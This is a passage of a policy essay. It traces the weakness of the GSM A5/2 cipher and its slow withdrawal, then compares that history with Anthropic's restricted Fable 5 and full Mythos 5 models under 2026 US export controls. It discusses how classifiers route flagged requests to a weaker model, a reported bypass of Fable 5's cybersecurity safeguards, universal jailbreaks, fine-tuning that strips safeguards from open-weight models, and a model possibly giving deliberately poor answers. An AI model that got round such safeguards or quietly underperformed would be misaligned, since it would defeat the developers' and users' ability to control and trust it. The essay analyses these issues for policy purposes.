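These attacks require the attacker to transmit, which costs more than passive listening and risks detection. The industry disagreed about how much this limited the attacks. *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004), from the operators' association GSMA, described the attack as technically complex and expensive, though feasible. But Rose, a Qualcomm engineer, wrote in *A precis of the new attacks against GSM encryption* (2003), prepared for the standard's security group, that commercial test equipment could already imitate a base station. Rose added that the hardware amounted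 to little more than two phones back to back.

### Two groups of customers

Biryukov and colleagues put the number of users in 2000 at about 130 million for A5/1 in Europe and another 100 million for A5/2 in other markets. Green had said in December 1999 that most GSM voice traffic used A5/2, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless A5/2 customers talked much more. The GSMA's proposal of May 2004 said the majority of operators used A5/2, while 3GPP's version said "some". A majority of operators need not have had a majority of customers, so the 100 million figure is more useful for estimating the harm.

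Those 100 million people had poor protection from the day they bought their phones. After 2003, anyone who could record their calls and run the right software could decrypt them without transmitting anything, so neither the customer nor the operator could have detected it. This was the foreseeable result of selling them a weak cipher, whatever exact strength the authorities intended.

The 130 million users in Europe were exposed because their phones were designed to support A5/2 as well as A5/1, the stronger cipher that their governments allowed and their operators used. An attacker had to work harder to reach them, because the attack required a fake base station close to the phone. Their operators couldn't protect them by refusing to use A5/2, because the attacker ordered the phone directly to switch to it.

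### Removing A5/2

The practical remedy was therefore to remove A5/2 from every phone. In September 2003, Rose's summary listed this as an obvious step, along with using a fresh key for every call or other service. Fresh keys would stop an attacker from reusing one key on later calls, but not from replaying an old random number. Tying the key to the cipher would also have fixed the flaw, and a joint group of the GSMA and 3GPP considered using spare bits of the random number to select the cipher. The GSMA judged that such technical fixes would take considerably longer than withdrawing A5/2, because they required changes to both phones and networks.

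In May 2004 Charles Brookson, who chaired the GSMA's security group, proposed withdrawing A5/2 by the end of 2005. The original reason for A5/2 no longer applied by then. According to the proposal, talks on exporting A5/1 to the networks that used A5/2 had concluded, and the GSMA could now supply it. Brookson also wrote, incorrectly, that no attacks on A5/1 had been published. Biryukov and colleagues had published theirs in 2000, and the paper that prompted the withdrawal contained another.

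3GPP changed its standard fairly quickly. A first draft from Siemens, which 3GPP discussed in November 2004, would only have stopped requiring A5/2 in phones. After comments from Vodafone, the final text, 3GPP's *Clarifying the support of algorithms within mobile stations* (2004), prohibited A5/2. But the ban applied only to phones built to Release 6, the newest version of the standard, so manufacturers could keep selling phones with A5/2 that were built to older versions.

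The best-known account of what followed is Harald Welte's *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm in GSM* (2010). Welte, who develops open-source phone software, blames operators and manufacturers for a delay from 1999 to 2007. He says the biggest blockers were unnamed North American operators and the PTCRB, a North American body that certifies phones. The meeting reports quoted in *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a timeline from the open-source project Osmocom, support part of this. In July 2006, some manufacturers were reluctant to remove A5/2 because operators still used it, and the GSMA was still trying to persuade operators "mainly from North America". The quoted reports don't mention the PTCRB, and "biggest" is Welte's judgement.

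The log of changes to the standard records a setback missing from Welte's account. In early 2006, 3GPP first recommended against including A5/2 in phones built to older releases. That October, its security group agreed to a Vodafone proposal to remove the cipher from those phones, but the plenary above it rejected the change. 3GPP did not prohibit A5/2 in them until September 2007. The 3GPP log for Release 1999, the oldest version concerned, shows the same sequence. Neither log records a reason for the rejection, so it is unclear whether the operators who resisted in July were behind it.

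It is also unclear why North American operators resisted. Welte points out that the United States had belonged to COCOM, so its operators should have been free to use A5/1 all along. An anonymous commenter under Schneier's *The Withdrawal of the A5/2 Encryption Algorithm* (2010), who claimed to have worked in GSM security, wrote that phones without A5/2 couldn't roam onto A5/2 networks, which would have cost operators revenue. But the GSMA noted in a September 2006 statement, reproduced by Osmocom, that A5/2 networks had always had to accept unencrypted connections because the earliest GSM phones lacked A5/2. New phones could presumably have connected in the same way. Operators may have seen little benefit in paying for an upgrade.

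By then the GSMA held that networks that hadn't upgraded should run without encryption, since A5/2 was no better than no encryption at all. This was reasonable against an attacker with the 2003 method, but A5/2 would still have stopped someone with a receiver and no codebreaking software. Some phones warn their owners when a call is unencrypted. The GSMA acknowledged concern that this might alarm customers, and pointed out that operators could switch the warning off through the SIM card.

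In July 2007 the GSMA reported very good progress and issued a closure report. Customers on A5/2 networks can fairly count the delay from 1999, when the first attack showed how weak their cipher was. For customers on A5/1, the public warning came in 2003, and the industry took four years to respond. Neither count includes phones already in use, which the ban on A5/2 in new phones did not fix.

### A5/3 and the same mistake

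In 2002, 3GPP specified A5/3, a much stronger cipher. GSMA's *LS on introduction and adoption of A5/3 and GEA3* (2002) records that by November 3GPP had asked manufacturers when they would include it. The initial target was to have it in phones and networks by October 2004. In May 2007 the GSMA complained of "virtually no support" and worried that the industry would have no backup if A5/1 was broken. The first successful A5/3 tests in the Osmocom timeline took place in November 2009, using ten phones from seven manufacturers on a live Swiss network. Nohl announced his public tables for A5/1 a month later.

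Even where operators installed A5/3, it used the same session key as A5/1. Barkan and colleagues had warned about this in 2003, before any network used A5/3, and suggested making its keys unrelated to those of the older ciphers. 3GPP did not change how keys were generated. The 2004 text that banned A5/2 also required every new phone to support A5/1 alongside A5/3, so an attacker could order a phone on an A5/3 network to use A5/1 and recover the shared key by breaking A5/1.

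Doing this during a live call was impractical when breaking A5/1 required either about two minutes of known plaintext or several minutes of computation. By 2010, Nohl could break it in about five seconds using two predictable messages, well within the 12 seconds that the standard allows a phone to reply. The acknowledgement that a phone sends when it starts encrypting is largely predictable. A5/1 had become the weak cipher that every phone still supported, and removing it would have been harder than removing A5/2 because most networks had nothing better installed.

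## Does the A5 case apply to deliberately weakened AI?

In 2026, writers looking for a precedent for AI export controls mostly chose the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann after PGP, his email encryption program, spread abroad. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) compares the new controls with that period. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) says the old controls failed because knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software, and that Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) applies the lesson to open-weight AI models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. It argues that these models resemble encryption more than centrifuges because people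 can copy the files.

But PGP was a strong program that a government tried to keep at home. The export-grade encryption that American rules once required in web software is closer to A5/2, because both were made weak for sale abroad. In 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, a downgrade attack that made some browsers then in use accept weak export-grade keys, about 15 years after the United States had dropped the requirement.

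Woodward and Rogoyski find the closest parallel in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and they argue that the possibility of being cut off led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. They also discuss COCOM, whose full members could use A5/1, and note that it restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the 2026 controls restricted access to a running service. Two web searches found no published comparison with the A5 ciphers, so the comparison below is original.

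### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April with an earlier model.

Fable 5 is used with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for signs of misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The Glasswing partners got the same underlying model at the same price, with the cybersecurity limits lifted. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in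 the rest.

Anthropic justifies having two versions by arguing that the full model would make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, while most customers want it for other things. The alternative was to keep the model from the public, as it had done in April. Anthropic admitted that the limits were stricter than ideal and would block some harmless requests. Before the launch, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

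On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that users would soon gain access to abilities Anthropic itself had called dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos 5. Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but CyberScoop also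 judged the abilities in the report to be well short of cutting-edge. Officials could still reasonably worry that a bypass with a harmless result might lead to a worse one, but they published no criteria for deciding when that worry justified a worldwide shutdown.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic kept the pairing in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

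The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which challenged encryption controls in court in the 1990s, opposed the order. It argued that code is speech, and that the government had singled out one company while leaving models with similar abilities to a voluntary testing scheme. It accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited, even-handed rules. The free-speech argument applies to the government's order but not to Anthropic's own decision to sell a limited version, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. Government and industry decisions were harder to separate in the case of A5/2, because the industry designed a weak cipher to satisfy governments' export rules.

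### Who bears the harm

A5/2 exposed its users to eavesdroppers. Fable 5's limits restrict what a customer can do, but they don't give strangers access to the customer's data. Someone who uses the model to draft reports will probably never notice them.

The purposes differ too. GSM's engineers recalled that secret services wanted phone traffic they could read, while Anthropic says it wants to stop its customers from attacking other people. Intelligence agencies still press companies over cryptography. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

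The distinction is less clear for security staff, because a defender looking for a flaw to fix and an attacker looking for one to exploit start with much the same work. CyberScoop reported complaints that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive tasks, and expected the new classifier to make this worse. Katie Moussouris, whom LMG Security describes as the only outside expert known to have read the Amazon report, called the controls an overreaction. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes her as writing that the ability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs".

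How much defenders lose depends on what attackers have. A Fable 5 customer can still get security help from Opus 4.8, so the limits leave nobody with less than they had in May. The limits do harm if attackers reach the level of Mythos 5 while most defenders do not. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries without their own frontier developers could lose the best models for defence and still face attackers with nearly equivalent ones. A company that can't find its own flaws is easier to break into, much as an A5/2 customer was easier to eavesdrop on.

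Anthropic's answer is tiered access, which gives vetted defenders Mythos 5. The company also planned to let more security organisations apply and to open a similar programme for biologists. This could work well for those it admits. But after the controls ended, Mythos 5 returned only to roughly a hundred vetted American organisations, according to *the crypto wars are back this time over ai models*, a post by the security vendor Corgea. Anthropic said it was working with the government to add international partners. Until it does, a foreign bank or hospital is rather like an operator outside CEPT and COCOM in 1993, because its access depends on its country rather than on how badly it needs protection.

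### What customers knew

Phone buyers could not have known that A5/2 was weak. As David Wagner complained in *Code breakers crack GSM cellphone encryption*, the GSM organisations disclosed that it was the exportable version but did a poor job of disclosing its strength. A business that knew the cipher was weak could have kept sensitive conversations off its mobile phones.

Anthropic announced Fable 5's limits at launch, named the subjects they covered, and said it would tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place. Customers therefore know roughly what is missing, and they can rephrase the question, apply for wider access or go elsewhere. Buyers of Nvidia's H20, a slower AI chip that the company designed for China to stay within American export limits, could also look up its performance and test it. Disclosure is probably the most important moral difference between Fable and A5/2,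 because GSM customers relied on a protection that wasn't there.

However, outsiders can't check a hosted model as thoroughly as they could check a phone. Marc Briceno could recover the ciphers' designs from a handset, but Fable 5 and its classifiers stay on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. A user can see that a request went to Opus 4.8, but would struggle to detect an unannounced limit, because a deliberately poor answer can look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is evidence about how well the known limits hold, but not about whether the published list of limits is complete.

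### One key and one model

The closest resemblance between the two cases is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, much as GSM's two ciphers shared a key. The abilities that Anthropic reserves for its partners are inside the model that the public uses, behind classifiers. Someone who gets past the classifiers can use those abilities without stealing Mythos 5. The government feared this in June.

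The victims would be different. An attacker who broke A5/2 could decrypt the calls of people using the stronger cipher. An attacker who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would gain nothing against Mythos 5's users in particular, but could use the model to attack anyone with vulnerable software. The GSM attack also worked by forcing a phone to use the weaker cipher, whereas a jailbreaker tries to avoid being switched to the weaker model.

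A broken cipher also fails more completely than a jailbroken AI model usually does, since one key opens every message encrypted with it. Anthropic says most jailbreaks are narrow and unblock one behaviour. It blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a narrow jailbreak will usually unblock only those. A universal jailbreak would be much more like recovering a key, and on 30 June the company said nobody had found one for Fable 5. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and a criminal who had found one would have little reason to report it.

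Barkan and colleagues recommended unrelated keys for GSM's different ciphers. Anthropic's arrangement has a partial equivalent, because flagged requests go to a separate model, Opus 4.8. That model doesn't have Mythos 5's abilities, so no phrasing can elicit them. But any request the classifiers miss goes to the full model. To separate the two versions completely, Anthropic would have to give the public a model that never had the dangerous abilities. If Moussouris is right about how closely those abilities are connected to coding skill, that model would also lack some of the coding skill that makes Fable 5 worth buying.

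### Repair and recall

Anthropic had its new classifier ready 18 days after the June order and could apply it to every customer at once. The mobile industry took four years to ban A5/2 even from new phones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the GSMA, which had to persuade operators and manufacturers around the world, while Anthropic adjusted its own filter. But the phone industry's main difficulty was that the weak cipher was in hardware that customers owned, and a hosted model doesn't have this problem.

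The same central control lets a government switch the model off. A5/2 customers had poor protection, but nobody in Washington could turn off their phones' encryption over a weekend. According to ISACA's *when intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, the question in the 1990s was whether a technology could leave the country, whereas access to a hosted AI system can disappear entirely. Corgea, which otherwise likes the crypto-wars comparison, concedes that this makes AI restrictions easier to enforce.

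Open-weight models are much more like GSM phones. Developers can't recall them after release, and users can get around their built-in safeguards by training them further, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. A developer that published a weakened model would rely on every copy staying weak.

A weakened model is more likely to stay weakened if the dangerous knowledge is kept out of its training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for several models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, and the filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. So removal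 can last much longer than a trained refusal, at least in small models and for a body of specialist facts. The ability to find software flaws is probably harder to remove, because it depends more on general skill with code than on particular documents.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes shifting the focus of control to hardware, which people can't copy like a file. Neither approach provides a way to recall a model after its release.

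Restrictions on hosted models also lose force because falling computing requirements let other developers reach the restricted ability themselves, without using Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate the requirement falls about 23-fold in three years, before counting cheaper chips. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) assumed that rival frontier models were at most a few months behind and open ones less than a year, so that any ban would only delay the problem briefly. The same process took about twenty years for A5/1.

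A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix their software. Anthropic can also loosen its limits when they stop being useful, and says it wants to narrow them. It has a stronger incentive to remove limits that annoy its customers than operators did to remove A5/2, though its new commitments to the government may make it more cautious about doing so.

### Foreign alternatives

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that denying American AI to foreigners drives them to other suppliers. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as free of borders. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic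 in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

Graylin and Rosenwasser are persuasive about the loss of trust but less so about its effects. Z.ai can't have built a model so quickly, so the order can explain how the model was marketed but not why it exists. The rise on OpenRouter began long before June, so most of it must have other causes, such as price. They also say that American chip controls may have sped up China's progress. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the progress China would have made anyway.

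The A5 case gives little support to the argument that weakened AI exports would push customers to alternatives. Operators outside the favoured countries built large networks with A5/2. They had good reasons to stay with GSM, including cheap handsets and roaming, and nobody had told them how weak the cipher was. AI customers know about the restrictions and can switch more easily. GPS is a better precedent, because governments knew the United States could cut off their access and paid for their own satellites.

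Whether a foreign model is good enough depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-engine flaws exploited to the most severe level, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
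| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. A foreign security team that has to imitate attackers to test its own defences may therefore get more from the weaker model.

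That option may not last either. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and note that China could hold back future ones. They advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the computers to run them.
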